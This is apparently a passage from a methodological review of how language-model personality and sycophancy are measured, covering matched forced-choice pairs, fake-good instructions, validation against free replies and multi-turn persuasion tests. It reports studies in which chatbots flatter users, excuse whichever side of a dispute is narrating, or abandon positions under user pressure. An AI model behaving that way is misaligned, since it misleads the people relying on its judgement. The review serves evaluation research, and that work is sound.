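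Each persona completed both formats under two instructions. The honest instruction asked the model to present itself "as you really are", and the fake-good instruction asked it to give "a really good impression". For each model and trait, the researchers measured the effect of the second instruction as

d_z = (average shift in score across personas) / (standard deviation of those shifts)

They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive value always meant a shift towards the desirable end.

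Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 results per format. The fake-good instruction moved all 45 rating results towards the desirable end, and the shifts were consistently large. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. They shrank most in the models whose ratings had shifted most, though some models still showed a non-negligible shift.

The matched pairs were often somewhat worse than ratings at recovering the assigned personas. For most models, the correlation between assigned and estimated scores under the honest instruction was still above 0.50, which Okada and colleagues class as acceptable.

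#### How much the matched pairs measure

Each persona gave 60 ratings but only 30 paired judgements, an imbalance the researchers acknowledge. This may have made the pairs worse at recovering the personas, and it may also make them look more resistant to faking. Fewer answers produce noisier scores, which increase the standard deviation in the denominator of d_z and so lower d_z even if the average shift is the same.

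A larger problem is that the pairs can barely detect the kind of faking being tested. Twelve of the 30 pairs set the high end of one trait against the low end of another, which should provide information about overall trait level, but all twelve involve neuroticism, whose low end is desirable. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure". If the questionnaire measured emotional stability instead of neuroticism, every pair would match high with high or low with low. Schulte and colleagues warn that inverting a trait in this way moves the problem without solving it.

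When the two statements in a pair are equally desirable, a model that makes itself look better on all five traits raises or lowers both utilities together, so its choice may barely change. Matching is meant to keep the scores from inflating, and it does so this way, but it doesn't show that the model answered more honestly. A persona that really is admirable on every trait would also be hard to detect, because it too would shift both utilities together.

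The recovery results can't show whether the pairs measure overall level. The correlations used to generate the personas imply that about 45% of the variation between personas is in how desirable they are across all five traits combined. A test that measured the relative levels of the traits perfectly and the overall level not at all would still correlate at about 0.74 with the assigned scores, which is above the 0.70 that Okada and colleagues class as strong. A better check would be to compare each persona's true and estimated averages across traits, as Schulte and colleagues did in their simulations.

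The desirability ratings came from two of the nine models under test. To check these ratings, the researchers had the same two models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones. This supports the ratings in general, but adjectives are simpler than statements such as "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists". The researchers caution that desirability varies with culture and context.

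They also note that they used only one questionnaire and synthetic personas, and that their statistical model treated each persona's honest and fake-good answers as coming from separate respondents. The ratings shifted about as much as people's do when researchers tell them to fake, but the human figures pool many questionnaires and scoring methods. The study measures faking on request, so a model that already presents itself as favourably as possible under the honest instruction would show no shift.

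### An earlier comparison with looser matching

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) gave six models a forced-choice test without personas and asked which statements best matched their "nature as an AI". Each item contained three statements about different Big Five traits, which the model ranked from most to least similar to itself. The study used five versions of the test, all built from the same 120 statements, and showed every item in all six possible orders. The models also rated each statement separately from 1 to 7.

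Both formats showed high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. On the rating scale, conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal, but when the models had to rank the statements, conscientiousness scored clearly higher than agreeableness in most models. Forced comparisons can therefore separate two traits that both get high ratings.

The results provide little evidence about social desirability. The statements in an item could differ by up to two points on a ten-point desirability scale, roughly ten times the largest gap Okada and colleagues allowed. The study also had no fake-good instruction, so it can't show whether the format made the scores harder to inflate.

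Li and colleagues report that the forced-choice answers were more consistent for five of the six models, but they measured consistency differently in each format. For forced choice, they checked how often a model kept two statements in the same order across the six presentations. A model that ranked only by position would score 0.50, and one that ranked at random would average about 0.66. The six models scored between 0.78 and 0.93.

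For ratings, the researchers compared a model's answers to statements describing opposite ends of a trait. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33, meaning its average ratings for the two ends, after reversing one set, differed by about 4.7 points out of a possible 6. A model that agreed with almost every statement would show this pattern. The two indices detect different faults, so a higher score for forced choice doesn't mean that forced choice is more reliable. The researchers also conclude that temperature affects forced choice less than ratings, but they varied the temperature only in the forced-choice test.

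The scoring also makes the trait levels hard to interpret. A statement describing the high end of a trait earned +1 if the model ranked it first, 0 if second and −1 if third, and the researchers reversed these scores for low-end statements. The models scored much lower on extraversion than they had with ratings, and Li and colleagues take the lower scores to be closer to the models' true characteristics. But extraversion scores would also fall if the models ranked the other traits above it. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give a similar example from human testing, in which scientists may score low on aesthetic interests only because their theoretical interests are so high.

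Li and colleagues found that phrases such as "insult people" could trigger a model's safety training. They repeated the forced-choice question until they got a valid ranking, and acknowledge that this may have made the answers less authentic.

### Traits with one plainly better pole

Statements about honesty are harder to match for desirability than statements about extraversion because people admire most honest conduct and condemn most dishonest conduct. The questionnaire that Li and colleagues used has four statements on morality, all describing the low end of the trait, so a respondent can look moral only by rejecting them.

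A tester could still pair a statement about honesty with an equally attractive one about another trait, such as "I tell the truth even when it puts me at a disadvantage" with "I help people even when it puts me at a disadvantage". The choice would then show whether the model puts honesty above kindness when describing itself. But a model that is both honest and kind could answer the same way as one that is neither, and a test of honesty needs to distinguish the two.

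Matching is also less certain at the ends of the scale. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both averaged 9.00, so every rating was a 9. The raters may have thought one more desirable than the other, but they could not rate either above 9.

A narrower trait may allow a real minimal pair. Suppose a user asks for comments on a report. One reply is "Two figures are wrong. The structure works well." The other has the same two sentences in reverse order. Both are true and equally informative, and raters might find them about equally good. The pair measures whether the model is blunt enough to put the bad news first, but not whether it would lie.

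Matching replies on social desirability can remove part of what a sycophancy test is meant to measure. If a tester tones down a flattering reply until users find it no more pleasing than the plain one, a sycophantic model has no reason to choose it. Raters should therefore score separately how pleasing each reply is to the user and how good it makes the assistant look to an outside observer. The tester should match the replies only on the second score.

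If two statements can't be matched for desirability, the tester can report the gap and repeat the test with a fake-good instruction, which tells the model to make a good impression. A large shift in the answers would show that they are easy to inflate. A small shift, such as choosing the honest statement 97% of the time when told to answer honestly and 98% when told to fake good, would leave it unclear whether the model is honest or was trying to make a good impression both times. To distinguish the two, the tester has to observe the model in a situation where lying would bring some advantage.

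## Checking whether forced choices predict behaviour in dialogue

When a user asks for comments on an essay, a chatbot doesn't pick between two prepared replies. It writes its own, and it can mix praise with criticism, ask a question or decline. A forced-choice score is therefore only a prediction about behaviour in dialogue, and the prediction can fail for four reasons:

- The model would almost never write either option.
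- The options show what the tester is measuring, and the model answers accordingly.
- The format removes a middle course or a refusal that the model would otherwise choose.
- Something earlier in the conversation changes the behaviour.

### Options the model would not write

Suppose a model gives "Your essay is a triumph from start to finish" a log probability of −40 and "Your essay is a failure from start to finish" −43. The difference of 3 makes the praise about 20 times (e³) as probable. But the model would write either sentence only about once in 220 quadrillion replies. Most of the time it might write something like "The argument is clear, but the second paragraph needs an example." The 20-to-1 ratio shows that the model favours extravagant praise over abuse, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model flatters.

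Every specific long reply is improbable, so a low probability alone does not show that a prepared option is unusual for the model. A 40-token reply with an average log probability of −1 per token has a total of −40, and it may be entirely typical. The tester should sample the model's own replies to the same prompt and compare their log probabilities with those of the prepared options. If sampled replies of similar length score between −20 and −28, options at −40 and −43 are far outside the model's usual range.

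Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared prepared replies with the model's own. They used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries with five prepared replies each. For each query, they sampled ten replies from the model and ranked all fifteen by log probability. The highest-ranked prepared reply had a median rank of 4. That median would have been 2 if the prepared replies had been just like the model's own, so they were somewhat less likely than the samples but not absurd. The check covers only the highest-ranked prepared reply for each query, but the study scored every reply that people's ratings had linked to a value or trait.

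### Questions that reveal the trait

The item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" makes it obvious that the questionnaire is about agreeableness. A model can give the answer that people approve of without being any more forgiving in conversation.

Song and colleagues tested eight open models with standard questionnaires about values and the Big Five personality traits. They then measured the probability that the models assigned to the Value Portrait replies, which show values and traits less openly. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

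Language models ranked values similarly on two questionnaires about the same values, with an average correlation of 0.74. Scores on the longer questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.31 with the probabilities the models gave to replies. For personality, the corresponding correlations were 0.77 and 0.26. But people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, even among people whose data was not used to label the replies.

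The models could usually tell what a questionnaire item measured. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on Value Portrait. Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to hide the trait. For instance, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's personality answers before the rewrite and 24% after. For the values questionnaire, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, but this fall was less certain.

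The rewriting experiment is good evidence that obvious wording makes a model's answers look more consistent. The low correlations with reply probabilities are harder to interpret, because the scoring did not use matched pairs. For each value, the researchers averaged the total log probabilities of the replies that expressed it, and different values appeared under different queries. A value would score low if its replies were long or about unusual subjects. Dividing by length did not remove the gap between the two methods, but that adjustment would not correct for subject matter. Subtracting the average score of the other replies to the same query would have corrected much of the problem.

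The replies may also have expressed the traits only weakly, since hiding a trait from the model can mean putting less of it in the text. In a flattery pair, by contrast, one reply has to flatter visibly, and showing the two side by side draws attention to the difference. Scoring each reply separately by its probability avoids presenting them together, though they may still be replies the model would never write.

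### When the middle answer is missing

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, first tested altruism with scenarios that offered a selfish option, an altruistic option and a balanced one. Every model chose "Balanced" every time. For the main study he removed the balanced option and gave 24 models 17 scenarios, three times each. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. On average, the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, with individual models ranging from 48% to 85%.

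Removing the middle option produced differences between models, which a test needs. But if the models would give balanced advice whenever they could, those differences describe a situation that users seldom create. Two invented models show how much the format can hide:

| | Selfish advice | Balanced advice | Altruistic advice | Altruistic share without the balanced option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 80% | 15% | 75% |
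| Model B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 75% |

The last column assumes that removing the balanced option leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. Under that assumption, both models score 75%, although Model B gives altruistic advice four times as often. To detect this difference, the tester can run the same scenarios with a middle option and a refusal option, and report how often the model chooses them. A model that nearly always chooses the middle option has a weak preference between the extremes, or at least one that rarely affects its answers.

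Andric also had the models rate their own altruism, and reports that they claimed to be 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. The two percentages are not comparable, because the 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 out of 7 converted to a percentage, not a forecast of how many altruistic options the model would choose. Andric's measure of behaviour is also a forced choice, in which the model advises a friend by answering "A" or "B". Across the 24 models, self-ratings and choices had a correlation of 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), so the two could be unrelated or fairly closely related.

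Open answers to other forced-choice items also seem balanced, though the evidence is thin. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a spot check on CDEval, a test of cultural values with two options per item. When GPT-4 answered six items in its own words, five of the answers favoured neither option.

### What came earlier in the conversation

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chatbots questionnaires about the Big Five and self-control, then tested their behaviour separately. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. A word-association task measured stereotyping, and a set of factual questions measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same when it reviewed its answers. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a moral dilemma,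 then saw it again alongside a user's opposing opinion.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the answers had some relation to the behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction expected from research on people, which is no better than chance, so a tester could not have used the questionnaires to predict the direction of the behaviour.

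Within each model, the runs differed only in temperature, system prompt and random seed, so there may have been little real variation in the trait to detect. Han and colleagues increased the variation by telling the models to be agreeable in some runs. The models' self-ratings clearly distinguished the runs with this instruction from those without it. Their sycophancy scores did so weakly at best, and the result depended on the instruction's wording.

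Broad traits predict specific behaviours poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), much the same team, therefore tried narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They compared Big Five items, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with questions about an intention or attitude towards one particular behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game.

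The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. In some runs, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, while in others the task began in a new conversation that didn't include the questionnaire. The table shows the average correlation within each model between answers to the narrower questions and behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
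| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the test items and the behaviour were in the same conversation, the average correlation between them for honesty, sycophancy and risk was 0.40, close to the correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and actions. The Big Five items barely predicted behaviour, whether in the same conversation or a separate one. With separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall.

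In the sycophancy test, the models described their intentions fairly consistently whether or not a task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two arrangements was uncorrelated (−0.02). Each questionnaire asked about a particular policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and acted as a weak instruction, because models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about. A forced-choice pair about flattery could influence the next reply in the same way, so the tester should collect choices and free replies in separate conversations, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend.

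A strong, stable correlation can still mislead, as it could for stereotyping. Models with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations in both arrangements. The researchers had expected this direction from studies of people, but a tester who took the stated intention at face value would have trusted the most biased runs most. The prediction therefore has to include the expected direction of the correlation.

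### Consistent choices that do not carry over

A model can choose consistently and still not act on its choices. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) had seven models make repeated choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals or enacting different policies. They worked out a ranking for each model from these choices, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices they had held back.

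The next experiment tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they preferred. Each model entered an imaginary writing competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts in a pair were identical except that one offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three judge models compared each pair of entries in both orders without seeing the outcomes offered.

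The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a clear advantage. The judges could detect better writing, since entries written after an instruction to try as hard as possible won 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful outcome lowered the win rate to 40.5%, compared with attaching no outcome.

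In the discussion under *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, one reader objects that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply is that harmful outcomes affected the writing in the same format, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This answers only part of the objection, because a model trained not to help make weapons might write a worse entry even if it thought the competition was imaginary.

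The experiment also tests for a broader effect than most trait tests need to predict. A flattery test, for example, has to predict whether the model flatters, but not whether the prospect of flattering someone improves its essays. Preferences may predict later behaviour better when that behaviour involves a similar decision. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences showed in their donation advice and refusals, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

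A model's measured preferences can differ even between two kinds of decision task. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models placed more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in one-off preference questions than their choices in strategic games implied. The mismatch did not affect every preference, since the weight they placed on inequality was close to zero under both methods.

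Single-word tests are even less like dialogue. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites findings that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates for those jobs. A word pair lets the tester tightly control what differs, but the association it detects may not affect a decision about a whole person.

### Evidence that the format matters less

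Some findings hold when the format changes. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, studied how characters manage their feelings in front of other people. They took 500 descriptions of emotional events from an existing collection and had GPT-5.4 add a social setting and three options to each: hiding the feeling, changing it from within, or expressing it openly. In one scenario, a person faces bullying at work while a new colleague watches. Five models answered as 50 fictional characters with known personality profiles.

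In GPT-5.4's answers, conscientious characters were more likely to change the feeling from within. The correlation was 0.60 when the personality scores came from human ratings of the characters and 0.65 when they came from a questionnaire the model filled in as each character. Emotionally stable characters showed the same tendency, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.85 respectively.

Forced choice could have created part of this pattern, because a character who chooses one option more often must choose the others less. Saim and Jiang therefore repeated the test with separate ratings of how likely the character was to take each option. The correlations broadly kept their directions, which is good evidence that the three-way choice did not produce them. But the ratings covered the same three prepared options, so they do not show whether a character would behave that way in a conversation.

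The study also tested GPT-5.4 with and without a character to play on a subset of 50 scenarios. Without a character, it chose to change the feeling from within in 68% of cases. Adding only a character's name and the film or series it came from cut the average to 37%. A score from a model with no system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a product that gives it a character.

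Comparisons with open answers have given mixed results. According to Didenko and colleagues, Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions about values. Han and colleagues call this a narrow form of consistency. Didenko and colleagues also describe STONIC, a benchmark in which the typical correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04. These results can both be right, because a model can express the same opinion in two formats without the corresponding value guiding what it does in a concrete situation.

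Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 scenarios with two defensible options each. Changing the topic, the model's role, the language or the temperature could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. Every version was a forced choice, so the experiment does not show whether this pattern holds in dialogue. If it does, a test might correctly identify which of two models flatters more but give a poor estimate of how often either does.

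### A validation procedure

Convergent validation of a flattery test checks whether models that score high on the flattery pairs also flatter more in their own replies. Discriminant validation checks whether the score predicts flattery better than it predicts unrelated traits. The second check is needed because a test can pass the first without measuring flattery specifically. This could happen if newer models score higher on the pairs and also show more of every trait the tester measures, including flattery.

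**1. Collecting held-out free replies.** This check needs new prompts of the same kind as those in the pairs, and none should have been used to write or select a pair. If the pairs concern cover letters, the prompts should too, since narrow questions predicted behaviour better than broad ones. Each prompt should start a new conversation, with the system prompt that real users will get and without options or any mention of flattery. Multi-turn behaviour needs its own test.

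The number of replies matters most when the trait is rare. If a model flatters in 10% of its replies, an estimate from 20 replies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which could hide most of the differences between models. With 200 replies to different prompts, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

**2. Blind labelling.** Labellers should not know the models' forced-choice scores. They should apply the rule that defined the target feature and separately count replies that take a middle course or refuse. A judge model can do most of the labelling, but people should check a sample of its labels for every model tested, because a judge that tends to favour flattering replies may fail to label them as flattery.

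The tester should write down the expected direction and the minimum correlation before looking at the replies. A minimum correlation of 0.5 might be enough for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it would be too low for approving a model for release, because it accounts for only a quarter of the variation between models.

Noise in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the pairs × reliability of the reply measure)

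Reliability here means how consistent a measure's results are, for example between two random halves of the prompts. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.55. A tester who requires a correlation of at least 0.7 would then reject a good test because the sample of replies was noisy.

Measuring the correlation between forced-choice scores and behaviour in dialogue requires enough models, because each model provides only one data point. Thousands of replies from five models still provide only five points. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. With 40 models, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.77. Several versions of one model count for less than the same number of unrelated models. If the tester wants to predict how one model behaves under different system prompts, each prompt provides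 a data point instead, and the result applies only to that model.

**5. Compare with an unrelated trait.** The tester measures a second trait, such as formality, with its own pairs and in the same free replies. An invented set of correlations across models might look like this:

| | Flattery in free replies | Formality in free replies |
|---|---|---|
| Score on flattery pairs | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Score on formality pairs | 0.10 | 0.58 |

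Each score predicts its own trait much better than it predicts the other trait. If the flattery pairs had a correlation of 0.55 with formality, their correlation of 0.62 with flattery would be weak evidence that they measure flattery. To compare the two correlations, the tester can resample the models many times and see whether the difference stays above zero. Praise and agreement would be a poor choice of traits for this check because they may actually be correlated.

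The tester should also check whether scores on the flattery pairs predict the length of a model's replies. If they predict length as accurately as they predict flattery, the tester should look for a difference in length between the two answers in each pair.

**6. The tester should check rates as well as rankings.** Suppose three models choose the flattering reply in 60%, 75% and 90% of pairs, and flatter in 1%, 2% and 3% of the replies they write themselves. The correlation is perfect, but anyone who read 90% as the third model's rate of flattery would be wrong by a factor of 30. The tester should publish both sets of figures, and use the pairs to estimate a rate only after fitting the relationship between the two on some models and testing it on others.

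**7. Finding the cause of a failed test.** A tester can rank the options among the model's own replies, add a middle option, ask a fresh copy of the model what the items measure, and collect the free replies again with and without the earlier turns. If the tester then rewrites the pairs, the new test needs new held-out prompts, because the old replies influenced the new pairs.

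## Testing one trait in free replies and longer conversations

A tester can run a controlled comparison on free replies by changing one thing in what the user says or in the model's instructions, then letting the model write its own reply to each version. Only the two inputs form a minimal pair, because the replies may differ in any number of ways. A judge model usually decides whether each reply shows the trait, which introduces errors of its own.

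### One dispute, told from both sides

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole* in which readers judged that the poster had done nothing wrong. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the flipped post, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o excused both, while Gemini 1.5 Flash excused only the daughter.

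The model sees each post in a separate conversation. For the main score, it can answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", using the forum's abbreviations. If s is 1 when the model excuses the narrator and 0 otherwise, and p′ is the flipped version of post p, then

score = (1/n) Σ s(pᵢ) × s(pᵢ′)

This is the share of pairs in which the model excuses both sides. It averaged 48% across 11 models, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%.

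The models also wrote free replies, and GPT-4o labelled each one for three features. The models validated the feelings of both narrators in 60% of pairs, gave both vague advice in 41%, and accepted both accounts in 76%.

Both posts in a pair describe the same events, but people wrote all the originals and GPT-4o wrote all the flipped versions. Having GPT-4o rewrite the originals too would reduce this difference, much as Reber and colleagues' double rewrite does. Each narrator also stresses their own reasons, so the model gets different evidence from each side.

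A model that excuses everyone would score 100% regardless of who the user is. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute. They were testing whether this would reduce sycophancy, but the results also help to separate leniency from deference. GPT-4o still excused both sides in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 68%, compared with 67%. The verdicts therefore seem to depend more on leniency, or on hearing only one side of the story, than on deference to the user. Validation of both sides fell much further, from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama, though this is partly because the user no longer had any feelings at stake.

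A tester could get a much closer pair by writing one neutral account of the dispute and ending it with either "I'm the mother" or "I'm the daughter". Both prompts would then contain the same evidence, so it would be easy to see if the model sided with whoever was asking.

### Users who agree, disagree or stay neutral

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to five-turn conversations. It tested 13 chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims, such as "Euthanasia should be legal". Claude Opus 4.6 played users who supported, opposed or were undecided about each claim. Claude followed a general plan for raising the pressure, but wrote each message in response to what the chatbot had just said.

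The researchers ran every conversation in two forms. In the direct form, the user kept asking for the chatbot's opinion. In the debate form, the user argued a case and never asked for an opinion. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then read the transcript and classified whether the chatbot's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it, stayed neutral or refused to answer.

The three verdicts on a claim determine which of nine labels the chatbot gets. A chatbot that agrees with the claim whoever is asking counts as holding a position. One that agrees with the supporter and disagrees with the opponent counts as sycophantic, whatever it tells the undecided user. The table shows the share of the 38 claims on which each selected chatbot was sycophantic.

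| Chatbot | Direct questions | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

The paper describes sycophancy as two to three times as common in debate, but the ratio of the medians is about 1.6. Part of the increase may come from the judge's instructions. In the debate form, the judge checked whether the chatbot conceded the user's arguments, so a polite "that's a strong point" could move a verdict towards agreement.

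The three conversations share the same claim, number of turns and plan for the user, but the user's arguments differ. A chatbot that gives way to any well-made argument also looks the same as one that defers to the user. With Opus 4.6 playing the user, chatbots that already held a position abandoned it in 71.0% of conversations, compared with 59.3% for the weaker Haiku 4.5, so the score depends partly on which model plays the user. Having the user pass on the same arguments as a stranger's, without endorsing them, would help to separate persuasion from deference.

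### Why later turns drift apart

Suppose two conversations about a cover letter start as a minimal pair, differing only in that one user adds "I'm really proud of it" to the opening message. The model's first replies will probably differ, so the users, and then the model, will be responding to different messages. By the fifth turn, the conversations may share little except the letter. If the proud user ends up with more praise, the cause could be the pride, an early compliment that the model later repeated, or a question that only one user happened to ask.

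Conversations that start identically can develop differently because both sides generate their words partly at random. Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, and the final verdict matched in 79.1% of them. The sycophantic label requires two particular verdicts, so if this rate applied to each independently, about 63% of such labels would recur in a second run (0.791²). Averages over many claims vary much less between runs. Running each conversation several times and taking the most common verdict would also reduce the variation.

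Replaying a fixed history limits the drift. The tester writes or records the first four exchanges, including the model's side, and gives the same transcript to the model twice with different final messages, such as "Should I send it?" and "I'm really proud of it. Should I send it?" Only the final message differs, so the pair is still minimal when the model answers. The model writes only the last reply, so sampling twenty replies to each version takes little compute.

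The changed message should come last. If it comes earlier, the recorded replies after it have to make sense in both versions, so they usually have to ignore the change. A transcript from another source may also contain replies that the model would never have written. To avoid this, the tester can let the model talk to a neutral user for four turns, make two copies of the conversation, and add a different ending to each. Each model then has its own history, which is more natural but makes models harder to compare.

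A replay that tests only the last message also misses most of any gradual change. Nogueira and colleagues re-judged a sample of the live conversations turn by turn. The share of replies that matched a partisan user's view rose from 22% to 71% over five turns of direct questions, and from 41% to 78% in debate.

The two methods therefore measure different effects. In a hypothetical case, a model praises the letter in 70% of live conversations with a user who is proud from the start and in 30% of those with a neutral user. When the tester replays the neutral history and adds the pride only in the final message, the model praises the letter 40% of the time. The final message thus adds 10 points in that history. The other 30 points come from declaring the pride earlier and from everything both sides wrote afterwards.

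### A hidden choice between two traits

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the forced choice in the instructions instead. A tester interested in flattery could tell the model to choose between being "flattering" and "frank", and to keep to that choice for the rest of the conversation without revealing it. The user then sends an ordinary message, such as a poem with a request for comments. A judge model reads the reply and names the trait that the tested model seems to have adopted.

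The user's message and the two options are the same each time, and the model writes a normal reply instead of an answer letter. Maiya and colleagues used this method to compare models before and after training them to have a particular character. Training spread the trait scores much further apart and made different models' rankings more alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) applied this method to nine recent models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran 10,256 tests on each model, drawing pairs of traits at random from a list of 144. GLM-4.5 Air judged the replies. The researchers chose it because it had received little of the training that turns a model into an assistant, and they hoped this would make it less biased.

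They converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The trait that the judge names takes points from the other one, and it takes more if it had the lower rating. In the standard version, a trait rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. GPT-5.1's creative traits, such as "poetic" and "playful", averaged 757, where 1000 is neutral. By this formula, a trait rated 757 would win about 20% of its tests against a neutral one. Elo scores depend slightly on the order of the tests, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once is safer.

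The nine models had similar preferences, with an average rank correlation of 0.76 between pairs. Six ranked "structured" first, and all nine put "sycophantic" and "foolish" in the bottom 15. They differed most on traits in the middle of the list. "Poetic" ranked 29th for GPT-4o, which the researchers tested separately, and 124th for GPT-5.1.

The low rank for "sycophantic" is weak evidence of how often these models flatter, because a model may be avoiding an unattractive word, as it might when describing itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both ranked the word near the bottom, but when users asked them directly for an opinion, Kimi mirrored the user's view on six times as many claims as Haiku did.

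The tests also provide limited data on each trait. The 144 traits form 10,296 pairs, so each pair was tested about once and each trait roughly 142 times. That is enough for a rough ranking, but a tester measuring one trait should use one well-matched pair of words with several hundred different user messages, naming the two traits in both orders.

The model also may not be choosing at all. Chatbots usually write structured replies, so a judge would tend to name "structured" even if the model had ignored the instruction. The tester can check this by collecting replies without the instruction and asking the judge to pick between the same two words. If the results match, the test has measured the model's ordinary style, which may still be useful but isn't evidence of a preference.

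### Comparing two free replies on a named trait

A judge can often pick the friendlier of two replies more easily than it can rate either one for friendliness. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit around such comparisons. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge model picks the reply that shows more of a named trait, or answers "both" or "neither".

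The toolkit reports a strength from −1 to 1, which multiplies two quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one of the replies. Cohen's κ measures how far the picks favour one model beyond chance, and with chance at 50% it equals 2p − 1, where p is that model's share of the picks. If the model wins w pairs and loses l out of n, the product simplifies to

strength = (2p − 1) × (w + l)/n = (w − l)/n

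Suppose model X is friendlier than model Y in 250 of 500 pairs, less friendly in 100 and tied in the rest. Model X's strength for friendliness is (250 − 100) / 500 = 0.30. A trait that seldom appears gets a strength near zero, even if one model shows more of it in every pair where it appears.

Findeis and colleagues compared six models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5's strength was −0.21 for "more verbose" and 0.34 for "more concise". The strengths differ in size, although the traits are opposites, because the judge treats the two wordings differently. In a larger set of Chatbot Arena replies, it marked "more verbose" as relevant to 96% of pairs and "more concise" to only 47%. A strength therefore depends on the wording of the trait as well as on the replies, and testers should compare strengths only when the wording is identical.

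These comparisons keep only the prompt the same, so replies from two different models can differ in any trait. Findeis and colleagues also compared the public release of Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that people had rated on Chatbot Arena. The experimental version had a strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.97 for verbosity and 0.96 for bold and italic text. A tester can't tell from these scores whether the judge would still have found the experimental version more enthusiastic if both versions' replies had been the same length.

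The comparison is a controlled test if the same model writes both replies and the two inputs form a minimal pair. For instance, the judge could compare the replies to the proud user and the neutral user and pick the one with more praise. The judge should not see the user's final message, which would reveal the expected answer.

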